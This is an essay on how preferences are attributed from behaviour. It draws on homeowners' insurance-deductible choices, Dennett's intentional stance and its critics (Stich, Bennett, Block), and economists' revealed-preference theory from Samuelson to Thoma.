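# Attributing preferences from behaviour: Dennett's intentional stance and externalism about the content of preferences

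## What a preference is and why attributing one is difficult

A preference is a ranking of one option above another that someone ascribes to a person. Economists attribute preferences to people based on what they do and say, chiefly what they choose, and use those preferences to explain and predict behaviour and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. It is less clear what such an attribution is about. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we understand one another by taking what he called the intentional stance, which means treating a person as a rational agent and working out which beliefs and desires would make sense of their conduct. Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, and the economist Glenn Harrison think that economists do much the same thing with statistics, and that the resulting preferences are not states inside anyone's head. Other philosophers and economists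 disagree, and an ordinary insurance purchase shows why the question is hard to settle.

Suppose a homeowner's insurance policy has a deductible of $1,000, meaning that she pays the first $1,000 of any damage herself. She chooses to pay another $74 a year to lower the deductible to $500. Her chance of making a claim in a given year is about 8.4 per cent, so the extra cover will save her about $42 a year on average. These figures are averages from *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013), which studied the choices of 4,170 households at a large American insurer. More than four in five of them chose a home deductible of $500 or less. *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (Sydnor, 2010) also found that most home-insurance customers take low deductibles at prices well above the average value of the cover.

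### Preference, misjudgement or mistake

Perhaps she preferred the cover at that price. Insurance usually costs more than it pays out on average, and a person who dislikes uncertainty can sensibly pay something to be rid of it. But the stakes here are small, since a $500 bill seldom ruins someone who owns a house. When Sydnor fitted the standard model of risk aversion to such choices, the estimated aversion was implausibly large. As the economist Matthew Rabin had explained in 2000, anyone that cautious about a few hundred dollars would have to be absurdly timid about large sums.

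She may instead have misjudged the risk. If she thinks the chance of a claim is 16 per cent, the cover is worth $80 a year by her reckoning, so $74 is a good price. A third possibility, which looks similar from outside, is that she knows the chance but gives it more weight than its size warrants, as people do when they say "I know it probably won't happen, but...".

Her purchase may also be a mistake. She may have misread the options, or agreed to whatever the agent suggested just to get off the phone. In either case, the purchase does not fit her beliefs and wants, whatever they are.

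A choice is an event, such as the homeowner ticking a box on a certain day. A preference is an evaluation that can outlast that day and need not lead to any choice. Someone who holds a raffle ticket prefers winning to losing but has no say in which happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to someone, so "she prefers the lower deductible" is a different claim from "the lower deductible is better". They are comparative because they always set one thing against another, whereas desires need not. The homeowner can desire both a low premium and a low deductible, and which she prefers matters only when she has to give up some of one for the other. Hausman (2011), in *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences*, adds that preferences in mainstream economics take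 into account everything relevant to value or choice. On that usage, her preference already reflects her liking for low premiums, so the two do not compete.

A belief concerns how things are, but philosophers group beliefs with desires and preferences as propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a way the world might be. A homeowner can believe that a pipe will burst this winter, fear that it will, or want it not to. What she believes, fears or wants is the content of the attitude, and the believing, fearing or wanting is the attitude itself. A preference has two contents, since it ranks one way the world might be above another.

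The content of a preference is hard to infer from behaviour. Economists commonly describe the things people rank as bundles of goods, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Similarly, our homeowner may prefer a small certain cost to a larger uncertain one, or she may prefer never having to ask her brother for a loan. Her choice of policy fits both, but in the second case a modest pay rise would end her interest in low deductibles. Some philosophers go further and hold that what a person believes or prefers depends partly on things outside their body, a thesis known as externalism about content.

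### Utility and probability in words

Economists summarise a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each option on a list a number, called its utility. Options she prefers get higher numbers, and options she ranks level get equal numbers. This assumes that her ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, she ranks one above the other or ranks them level. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks one option above a second and the second above a third, she also ranks the first above the third. The utilities 1, 2 and 3 record the order of three options as well as 1, 50 and 900 do.

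Preferences can be summarised with numbers only if they are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, and a dealer swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 10 cents each time. She now has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. No set of numbers could represent her ranking, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

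People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which raises the question of whether observers discover consistency in people's preferences or assume it when interpreting them. The philosopher Donald Davidson leaned towards the second view. He argued that we would not know what to make of a measurement of length on which "longer than" was not transitive, and that we must likewise try to interpret "preferred to" as transitive. If he is right, attributing preferences to people always involves assuming some rationality on their part.

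Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean pleasure, and thought that people prefer whatever gives them more of it. After Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way of measuring pleasure, economists stopped using utility to explain preferences and used it only to record them as numbers. That is the sense used here, so saying that the homeowner bought the cover because it had more utility for her doesn't explain her choice, but only repeats that she ranked the cover higher.

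A ranking alone is not enough for risky options. One also has to know how much better the person considers one outcome than another, which economists learn from the gambles she will accept. They can then calculate a risky option's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the homeowner keeps the $1,000 deductible, a year without a claim gets a weight of roughly 92 in 100, and a year in which she is $1,000 out of pocket gets roughly 8 in 100. If losing a second $500 matters more to her than losing the first, the bad year lowers the average by more than the dollars alone would, and she will pay more than $42 to reduce that loss.

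### What the evidence can separate

A single purchase is not enough to identify the preferences behind it, because households with different preferences can make the same choice. Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that a household with a 5 per cent chance of a claim would pay about $75 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500, although the reduction is worth $25 on average. The household might pay this much because it mildly dislikes losses in general and acts as if the chance of a claim were 11 per cent. But a household that acted on the actual 5 per cent chance would also pay about $75 if it were about twenty times as averse to risk.

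Observing more choices helps distinguish the two households. At a 2 per cent chance of a claim, the household that inflates the probability would pay $57, and the very risk-averse one only $34. Barseghyan and colleagues used differences of this kind in data that included menus with several deductibles. They concluded that households mostly act as if small chances were bigger than they are, treating a 2 per cent chance like one of 8 per cent and a 10 per cent chance like one of 16 per cent.

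A household may act as if a 5 per cent chance of a claim were 11 per cent because it believes the chance is 11 per cent, or because it believes the chance is 5 per cent and gives the possibility extra weight. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish these cases, and that the difference is irrelevant for predicting simple choices of this sort. Yet the first explanation is about what the household believes, and the second is about what it prefers. The obvious next step would be to ask the households how likely they thought a claim was, but this would help only if they had a definite figure in mind.

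An observer therefore cannot attribute beliefs and preferences one at a time. Almost any purchase looks sensible if the homeowner's beliefs are gloomy enough, and her beliefs hardly matter if her preference for security is strong enough. Harrison and Ross, in *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*, accept that each attribution depends on the other but deny that this is a vicious circle. On their account, an observer starts by attributing beliefs and preferences together, tests that attribution against everything else the person does and says, and revises it as more evidence comes in. That seems right as a description of how we deal with each other, but the revisions may never converge on one answer. In the insurance data, two answers remained even after a great many choices.

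Attributing preferences is also difficult because people can choose mistakenly. If every choice revealed a preference for the thing chosen, nobody could make themselves worse off, by their own standards, by buying insurance. Harrison and Ross reject that supposition because people do buy bad policies and economists need to be able to say so. Economists use "welfare" in a technical sense, narrower than well-being, to mean how well a person does by their own attributed preferences. If each new choice rewrote those preferences, economists could not use welfare to judge the choice. The example comes from *Evaluating the expected welfare gain from insurance* (Harrison and Ng 2016), an experiment that estimated people's attitudes to risk in one task and used those estimates to judge their insurance purchases in another. Whether people bought a policy was a poor guide to whether it was good for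 them by that standard.

A later experiment gives some idea of what such mistakes look like. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare consequences of the compound risks of index insurance*, offered 202 students 54 insurance policies each. The policies paid out when an index matched the student's loss and could fail to pay when it did not, so judging one meant combining two chances. The students bought in 59 per cent of the decisions, but the preferences the researchers had estimated from their choices among lotteries implied that they should have bought in 50 per cent. Students who had trouble combining chances bought 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers displayed the combined chances, such students bought 59 per cent of the time, the same as everyone else. Since the extra purchases disappeared when the researchers did the multiplication, it is hard to see them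 as expressing a considered preference.

Another result from the same experiment casts some doubt on the method. Students who had trouble with combined chances made the choice that fitted their estimated preferences 44 per cent of the time without the display and 49 per cent with it, no better than tossing a coin. They may have remained confused, or preferences estimated from lotteries may not carry over to insurance, in which case some of the "mistakes" are the observer's. Harrison and Ross acknowledge that such judgements assume that people's attitudes to risk are stable, to some specified extent, from one setting to the next.

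### Three questions about the same preference

People who argue about cases like these often conflate three questions. How do we find out what the homeowner prefers? What is it for her to prefer it? And where, if anywhere, is the preference?

People who disagree about what a preference is can still agree on much of the evidence for what someone prefers. They can look at what she buys, and they can ask her. But some may treat her answer as one more piece of behaviour to interpret, while others may treat it as a report from someone with special access to her own mind.

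People can agree that choices are evidence of preferences and still disagree about what a preference is. Physicists learn about electrons from instrument readings without concluding that electrons are readings. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend the view that preferences are likewise real, unobserved things that explain what we observe. One can also accept choices as evidence and deny that any such unobserved thing explains them.

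A person can deny that preferences are in the head without denying that people have them. A homeowner's mortgage is real and explains much of what she does with her salary, but no examination of her body would reveal it. Her blood pressure is also real, and a doctor can measure it with a cuff on her arm. This comparison doesn't settle whether preferences are more like mortgages or more like blood pressure.

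There are three main views of what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. Mentalists hold that they are real mental states for which choices are evidence. Those who follow Dennett hold that a person has the preferences that an observer taking the intentional stance would attribute to them to make the best sense of all their behaviour, across the full range of their circumstances.

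The answers differ on how the homeowner could have gone wrong. For a mentalist, her mistake would be a mismatch between her mental state and what she did with the pen. For a follower of Dennett, it would be that this purchase conflicts with the preferences that best fit the rest of her conduct. A behaviourist can call the purchase an exception to her usual pattern, but has to explain why it counts as an error and not just as part of a more complicated pattern.

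Anyone who advises, treats or makes policy for people based on what they are said to want has to take some position on what a preference is, usually without noticing. A financial adviser who moves a client into safer funds relies on a judgement about what the client wants. So does a doctor who must decide which desire to side with when a smoker wants both to quit and to have a cigarette. Governments must decide how far to defer to people's choices, given what psychologists have found about human error. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) traces the consequences of that question for regulation and cost–benefit analysis. Barseghyan and colleagues describe one such consequence for insurance. If households overestimate their chance of a claim, there is a case for telling them the true figure. If they already know the figure but still weight it heavily, there is less reason to educate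 them, and perhaps none.

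## Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. People also usually use the intentional stance to predict one another.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could follow the electrical energy from the keyboard through every circuit until the computer printed its reply. Nobody would do this, because there are too many variables, but people do take the physical stance when something breaks. You don't need to know anything about chess or programming to predict that a flooded computer won't work.

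A player who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions by hand and work out the move. We treat most household objects this way. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and then we have to go back to physics.

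By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent did better to work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the computer's information about the game, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough for the machine to choose rationally. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain intentionality as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has but an iceberg lacks. This sense of "intentional" has little to do with doing things on purpose.

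Such a prediction depends on what the player thinks the computer knows. If it knows that she is too fond of swapping knights and bishops, its best move against her may be a poor move against anyone else. She usually can't narrow its options to a single move, but Dennett thought that the intentional stance typically rules out about nine in ten of the legal moves and leaves a handful worth considering, which is still a great help to her.

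Moving from physics to design to rationality makes prediction easier but riskier. If the three methods disagree, the physical prediction takes precedence, provided that making it is feasible. The same person can switch between methods, treating the computer as a rational opponent during the game, as a design when she rewrites its program, and as a physical object when it needs repair.

### From a person's circumstances to an act

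On Dennett's account, we predict people the way the player predicts the computer. We decide to treat someone as a rational agent, then work out what they ought to believe, given their place in the world, and what they ought to want. We predict that they will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. "Ought" here refers to what a well-designed creature in that position would believe and want, not to a moral obligation.

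Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a person all the truths that are relevant to their interests and that their experience has made available. Someone who has spent an hour in a room could easily have learned the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but we don't assume that they did, since hardly anyone cares. We do assume that a man who watched somebody load a gun knows that it is loaded, and we would want a very good explanation before accepting that he doesn't. False beliefs always need such an explanation, and it usually includes many true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes what Jones told him may be right that Jones said it and that Jones is clever.

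To attribute desires, one starts with a short list that includes survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain and entertainment, then adds whatever the person believes to be good for them or the best means to something else they want. Odd or harmful desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. One first assumes that the person is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as the evidence requires.

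One of Dennett's examples shows how much an observer can predict this way. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and the observer hears only her side of the call. She greets the caller fondly, checks that he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to buy wine on the way and drive carefully. The observer predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

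To make this prediction, the observer treats the caller as rational and attributes some beliefs to him. The caller has just heard the request, so he believes that there should be wine at dinner. He lives in the house, so he knows the way, and he has presumably passed a shop that sells wine. The observer also attributes desires to him, such as a pleasant evening, a contented boss and no car accident. A person with those beliefs and desires will stop at the shop, get back into the car and drive home. The observer has also attributed a preference, since the caller would evidently rather arrive a little later with wine than a little earlier without it, although the observer has never seen him choose between the two.

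The same rule gives some guidance about the homeowner and her deductible, but less. She has seen the quotation, so we should assume she knows the extra cover costs $74 a year. Nothing in her experience has shown her that the chance of a claim is 8.4 per cent, so we shouldn't assume she knows it. We can't work out from the rule what figure, if any, she has in mind, which is the question the insurance data left open.

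Dennett saw that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other. A man standing under a tree probably believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. His standing there is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Harrison and Ross rely on repeated revision to escape this circle, whereas Dennett assumes that the man is rational, which gives the observer somewhere to begin. On his view, people generally believe and want what they ought to, so the observer can attribute those beliefs and desires before seeing them do anything. He thought economic predictions succeed, to the extent that they do, for a similar reason.

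Dennett argued that without the assumption of rationality, we could predict nothing from a person's beliefs and desires, because someone whose beliefs and desires were perfectly sensible might still do something utterly stupid.

### Why an attribution can be true

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the intentional stance was useful. A method can be useful without describing anything real, as when sailors navigate by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere. He wrote that his definition did not commit him to the view that chess computers really have beliefs, and that calling them beliefs or something else made no difference to the predictions. By 1981 he was arguing that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

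Dennett distinguishes things that have beliefs and desires from things that we can merely describe as having them. He considered the lectern he was speaking from, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them gives us no new predictions. Attributing beliefs and desires to people gives us a great many predictions that we could get in no other practical way.

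The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection to Dennett. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict human behaviour particle by particle. They wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. If we have beliefs only because others find it convenient to attribute them, then from the Martians' point of view we don't have any, and whether someone is a believer depends on how clever the observer is.

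Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. But the broker could have dialled with a different finger, or sent a colleague to place the order, and the market would have responded in the same way. Someone who doesn't know that all these events are ways of ordering 500 shares doesn't understand the market, however well they predict it.

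The Martians could repeat their calculation a million times, each time for a different finger, and get the same correct closing price without knowing why the results agreed. In a contest with a human being to predict what will follow Mrs Gardner's telephone call, a Martian would have to calculate the car's route and every near miss at a junction. It would seem like magic to him that the human got the same answer from hearing one side of the conversation.

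That leaves the question of what it means for a pattern to be real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered it with pictures of 900 dots each. A simple program produced all of them by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row to make five black bars, and it added varying amounts of random error. In some pictures the bars are nearly perfect, in others they are speckled but obvious, and in one the errors have made them impossible to see.

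Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of one of these pictures. You can always send it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits (yes-or-no answers). If the picture has only a few errors, it takes fewer bits to send the rule for making bars and a list of the errors. Dennett says there is a real pattern in the data if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody ever notices the pattern. He took this test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness.

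Information theory gives a rough idea of the saving. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 70 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, it takes about 730 bits, which is still a saving. If half are wrong, it takes about 900 bits, and the rule saves nothing. So a pattern can be real despite a good deal of noise, but with enough noise it no longer exists.

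For many purposes, it is enough to know that the picture shows bars with about 25 per cent noise, without knowing which dots are wrong. Dennett thought that we treat each other's behaviour the same way. We describe someone as careful with money, expect them to behave accordingly, and accept the exceptions. The description is short and often right, and it lets us predict their behaviour better than chance.

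Dennett's other example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This is the only rule, and the state of every cell is visible. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer on the grid from about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over many thousands of ticks, or by looking for a good chess move.

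This example seems stronger than the Martian one because the observer knows all the physics of the grid and can check any cell. She could know everything about the cells and still overlook the regularity that the chess description picks out, so the description doesn't make up for missing information.

### Between realism and instrumentalism

An instrumentalist about preferences holds that they are devices for predicting behaviour, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. A realist holds that people really have preferences. Dennett wanted to keep part of each view. In *True Believers* he called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, but one that we can discern only by using the intentional strategy and confirm only by the strategy's success.

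Dennett liked to compare beliefs with centres of gravity. You can't cut out a chair's centre of gravity, but the chair will fall over if you tilt it until that point is no longer above the legs. He reported with some amusement that one critic objected to the comparison because centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and another because they are obviously real.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was a realist of a stronger kind. He thought beliefs are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language, and that the pattern in our behaviour is an imperfect copy of a cleaner pattern inside. In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of this to prove correct, but he insisted that Fodor was making two claims. Dennett thought it beyond reasonable doubt that there is a pattern in what people do, but he thought the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it might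 be false. Evolution can shape a bird's wing to suit the laws of aerodynamics without writing those laws in the bird, and a person's behaviour might likewise conform to rules of good reasoning that are not written in the brain.

Dennett placed Paul Churchland at the other extreme. Churchland denied that beliefs are real and expected neuroscience to find a far better pattern. Dennett considered this expectation a hunch, and pointed out that a neural description might be too cumbersome to be worth using. Richard Rorty's view lay between Churchland's and Dennett's. Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. Dennett replied by comparing the intentional stance with astrology, which also offers its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He pointed out that people have got rich by selling astrological predictions but nobody has got rich by betting on them, whereas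 we bet on each other's beliefs and desires all the time and mostly win.

On this view, a claim that someone has a certain preference can be true or false, but it need not describe any particular part of them. The claim is wrong if it doesn't fit what they do. Dennett held that in some cases, such as self-deception, there is no fact about exactly what a person believes or wants. He also allowed that two different attributions might fit someone equally well.

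Dennett ended *Real Patterns* by declining to say whether his view was realism or instrumentalism, since he found the view clearer than either label. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far the account commits Dennett to realism, and proposes a stricter test based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. The pattern is really there if a short program can do the interpreting. A test like this may be needed, because compression alone shows that data contain some pattern, but not that "she prefers certainty" is the right description of it.

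### People who reason badly

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought the problem with Dennett's account was its assumption of rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay written some thirty years before this reprinting, Stich (2011) describes buying lemonade from a neighbour's boy who gives him the wrong change. Stich concludes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat Stich out of the other two. But an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from his other beliefs, and so is never bad at sums. If having beliefs requires being such an agent, we can't say that the boy has beliefs but is bad at sums.

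Desires raise a similar problem. Stich imagines a man who collects spiders and spends his holiday hunting for one in the Nevada desert, although he dislikes the heat and doesn't find spiders pretty. It would be harsh to call this irrational, but it is hard to see why he ought to want the spider. Most preferences that interest economists are like this. No theory of rationality implies that a homeowner should prefer a $500 deductible, or that anyone should prefer tea to coffee.

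Dennett had two replies, which Stich calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, attributions of belief and desire break down when people are irrational, and we then have to explain their behaviour from the design stance, as we might explain a faulty machine. Dennett argues that serious breakdowns should be rare because natural selection favours creatures that mostly believe what is true. Stich answers that natural selection favours whatever helps a creature survive and reproduce, and false beliefs sometimes do. An animal that avoids every food resembling one that once made it ill will be wrong about most of those foods, but it will be safe.

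The soft line is to start from ideal rationality and adjust our predictions as we learn from experience where people in general, and this person in particular, tend to go wrong. Dennett came to accept that we do this constantly, but he maintained that such knowledge is an addition to a framework that remains one of rationality. He had earlier used the comparison of a group of bad chess players who make three illegal moves a game without noticing. We would say that they are playing chess incorrectly, not that they are playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves.

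Stich prefers the soft line but thinks it appeals to the wrong standard. In his view, we compare other people with ourselves. He describes two men who work at a factory where there has been an explosion. Oscar, an engineer, had data from which the danger followed logically, but only by a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Otto had memorised an instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. He saw the light and remembered the instruction, but it never occurred to him to give the order. Both failed to draw a conclusion that an ideal reasoner would have drawn. We excuse Oscar at once because we can easily imagine making his mistake ourselves, whereas Otto's story is so strange that we suspect him of hiding something.

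Stich seems to be right about how we decide which mistakes to expect. We can't tell from an ideal of rationality that sums are harder for small boys than for accountants. But Dennett can still say that we need a standard of correct reasoning to recognise a mistake at all. We judge the boy to be bad at sums because there is a right amount of change and we take him to be trying to give it. Similarly, the researchers needed a standard of how much index insurance was right for the students to be able to say that the students bought too much.

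Dennett has to concede more in the case of the spider collector. We learn what the collector wants by watching him and asking him, and we rely very little on what he ought to want. We assume he is rational afterwards, when we infer that he will go to Nevada because he wants that spider and knows it lives there. This weakens Dennett's rule about desires but leaves the rest of his method intact. It also suggests that we need more evidence to attribute preferences to people than to attribute everyday beliefs, many of which we can guess from where they have been.

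### Thermostats

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. Many readers took this as proof that his account had gone wrong. If thermostats have beliefs and desires, then we say little about a person when we say she has them too.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offered a remedy that he called the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The rule "whenever it detects the chemical, it waves its tentacles" covers all the facts, so we don't need to say that the creature wants food. A different animal runs after food, swims after it and climbs for it,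 prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. These episodes share no single trigger or movement, but each tends to get the animal something to eat, so we are justified in saying that it wants food. This explanation also lets us make new predictions, for instance that the animal will dig if the food is underground.

The condition also helps settle what an animal wants. Suppose an animal usually snaps up flies but occasionally swallows a bit of windblown bark. It might want flies and sometimes be mistaken, or it might want anything small and dark. Bennett advises looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores bark whenever it has another chance to eat some, then it wants flies and swallowed the bark by mistake.

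Thermostats fail this test, since one simple mechanism accounts for everything they do. Dennett doubted in his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), that the test draws a firm line. Where one theorist sees a single desire for food, another may see many separate reflexes with a convenient label. Dennett thought that such cases differed only in degree, and that his own rules already achieved what Bennett wanted, since they forbade attributing more than the behaviour required.

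Bennett agreed with Dennett that it was a matter of degree, and added only that some things don't qualify at all. His condition has the advantage of telling an observer what to look for. If the homeowner also keeps her savings in cash and turns down jobs that pay by commission, a preference for certainty connects several things she does. But if we know only that she chose a low deductible, attributing the preference to her adds little to saying that she chose it.

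### A machine with stored answers

Under the intentional stance, the beliefs and desires we attribute to a system don't depend on how its internal processes produce its behaviour. Stich recalls Dennett's example of a robot that does everything a woman named Mary does but computes its actions quite differently. Because the same attributions predict both equally well, Dennett attributes all of Mary's beliefs and desires to the robot.

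Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that this kind of indifference is a mistake. He defended psychologism, his term for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. His argument rests on an imaginary machine, which McDermott (2013) describes in detail in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Programmers store every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party gives sensible replies. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It continues this way for an hour, always replying sensibly. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

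Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument applies equally to preferences. The machine could discuss insurance, choose a deductible and defend its choice. A person who took the intentional stance towards it would attribute a dislike of risk to it and would predict its later remarks quite well, even though, if Block is right, the machine doesn't dislike anything.

Dennett's remarks about complexity suggest one answer. In *True Believers* he notes that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply the machinery it needs, so a finite brain must have some compact way of generating behaviour. Block's machine has none, so it would have to be enormous. Even if the other party spoke only 40 times in the hour and chose each time from a thousand remarks, the machine would need about 10<sup>120</sup> stored replies, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup>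 atoms. Anything that could exist and behave so well would have to work in some other way. This makes behaviour good evidence of a suitable inner organisation, and Dennett says that his test, though it looks shallow, severely constrains the internal organisation of anything that passes it.

But Block needs only the possibility of such a machine, since he wants to know what intelligence is, not how to detect it. McDermott therefore challenges Block's verdict that the machine is not intelligent. Automatic rules could speed up a program that models a human mind by working out its answers in advance, and if applied far enough, they would turn the program into Block's table. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, it is not obvious at what stage they disappeared. In his view, we think the machine is stupid because we picture the simple device that searches the table, when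 we should consider the whole table.

Stich has a related example that avoids the problem of size. Suppose we found that some apparent people were flesh puppets that Martians controlled by radio. Dennett conceded that this discovery would upset our view of them as believers. Stich asks why it should, since we could still predict the puppets just as well from the intentional stance. A defender of Dennett could answer that the beliefs and desires are real but belong to the Martians, because attributing them to the Martians would predict what happens if the radio fails or a Martian falls asleep. That seems a fair answer, but it requires looking beyond the puppet's behaviour to what produces it.

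## What economists take preferences to be

Many economists would rather not theorise about what goes on in people's minds. They can predict a good deal from shopping receipts, insurance records and experimental results alone. Some conclude that a preference is only a pattern in such records. Most philosophers of economics think this is wrong, though a few have recently defended it. Ross disagrees with both groups.

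### Samuelson's two baskets

Hands, a historian of economic thought, divides the history of choice theory into three stages. By the end of the second, in the 1930s, economists were using utility only to record rankings. The third stage began with a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson, although revealed preference did not really become a separate stage until the 1950s. Samuelson thought that rankings were as unobservable as satisfaction. He wanted to derive what economists believed about demand from restrictions on people's purchases, without mentioning preference or utility.

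Economists now call his main restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper spends her whole drinks budget each week on packets of coffee and tea. Basket A is four packets of coffee and one of tea, and basket B is one of coffee and four of tea. In the first week coffee costs $4 a packet and tea costs $3, so A costs $19 and B costs $16. She buys A. Since she could have bought B for less, her purchase reveals a preference for A over B. The weak axiom requires that she never buy B when she can afford A.

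Now suppose she buys B in the second week. If coffee has gone up to $6 and tea still costs $3, her choices don't conflict, because B costs her $18 and A would have cost $27. But if coffee has fallen to $3 and tea has risen to $4, B costs her $19 and A would have cost only $16, so she has now turned down each basket when she could afford it. No single ranking fits both purchases, even one that ranks the baskets equally, since each week she could have had the basket she turned down and another packet as well.

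In general, let p be the prices when she buys A and q the prices when she buys B, and write p·A for the cost of A at prices p. The axiom is that if p·A ≥ p·B, then q·A > q·B. An economist can check whether her purchases satisfy the axiom using only her receipts.

The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can obey it and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, like the stamp collector. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger rule that excludes such circles of any length, and showed that anyone who obeys it buys as if she were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, although the weak axiom had been introduced to get rid of utility.

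Economists can use these techniques without accepting behaviourism about preference. They can also accept that choices are the only evidence economists should use while thinking that choices are evidence of something else. A behaviourist further claims that choices are all there is to a preference, at least as economists use the word. She can still be describing her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine, so long as she uses the word in a more technical sense at work.

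### Reasons to leave psychology out

In a 2008 essay, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the best-known recent defence of keeping psychology out of economics. They argued that economists and psychologists ask different questions and therefore need different concepts and evidence. Expected utility theory makes claims about what people choose, not about their brains. If a scan showed that the homeowner felt dread as she signed for the lower deductible, that would not count against the theory. Psychology might suggest a new hypothesis to an economist, but the economist could test it only with evidence about choices.

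Ross (2022), in *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, dismisses this as isolationism. He complains that Gul and Pesendorfer mostly assert what economics should be about without arguing for it, and he knows of no prominent economic theorist who fully agreed with them in print. Their argument shows that brain scans can't refute a theory that is only about choices, but not that economic theories should be only about choices, which is what their critics deny.

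The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) offers a different argument in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. She accepts that beliefs and desires explain what people do, but denies that the preferences in economists' models are among those desires. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the house. Her flatmate can easily explain the switch. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but she had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

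Her pattern of choices is harder for an economist to model. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", she has chosen each over the other. She isn't indifferent, since on each day she would have gone to some trouble to get the drink she chose. To find a consistent ranking, the economist has to describe the options in more detail, such as "coffee on a day without a meeting, when there is plenty left and she isn't late".

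Thoma argues that people seldom have preferences about anything so detailed. On an ordinary morning, half asleep, she thinks of coffee and makes some. She hasn't compared it with tea under every combination of meetings, lateness and supplies. She acts on a liking for the taste or, before a meeting, on a wish to stay calm. The detailed ranking summarises what she does, and an economist can use it to work out these simpler desires. Thoma thinks that calling the ranking itself a state of her mind adds nothing.

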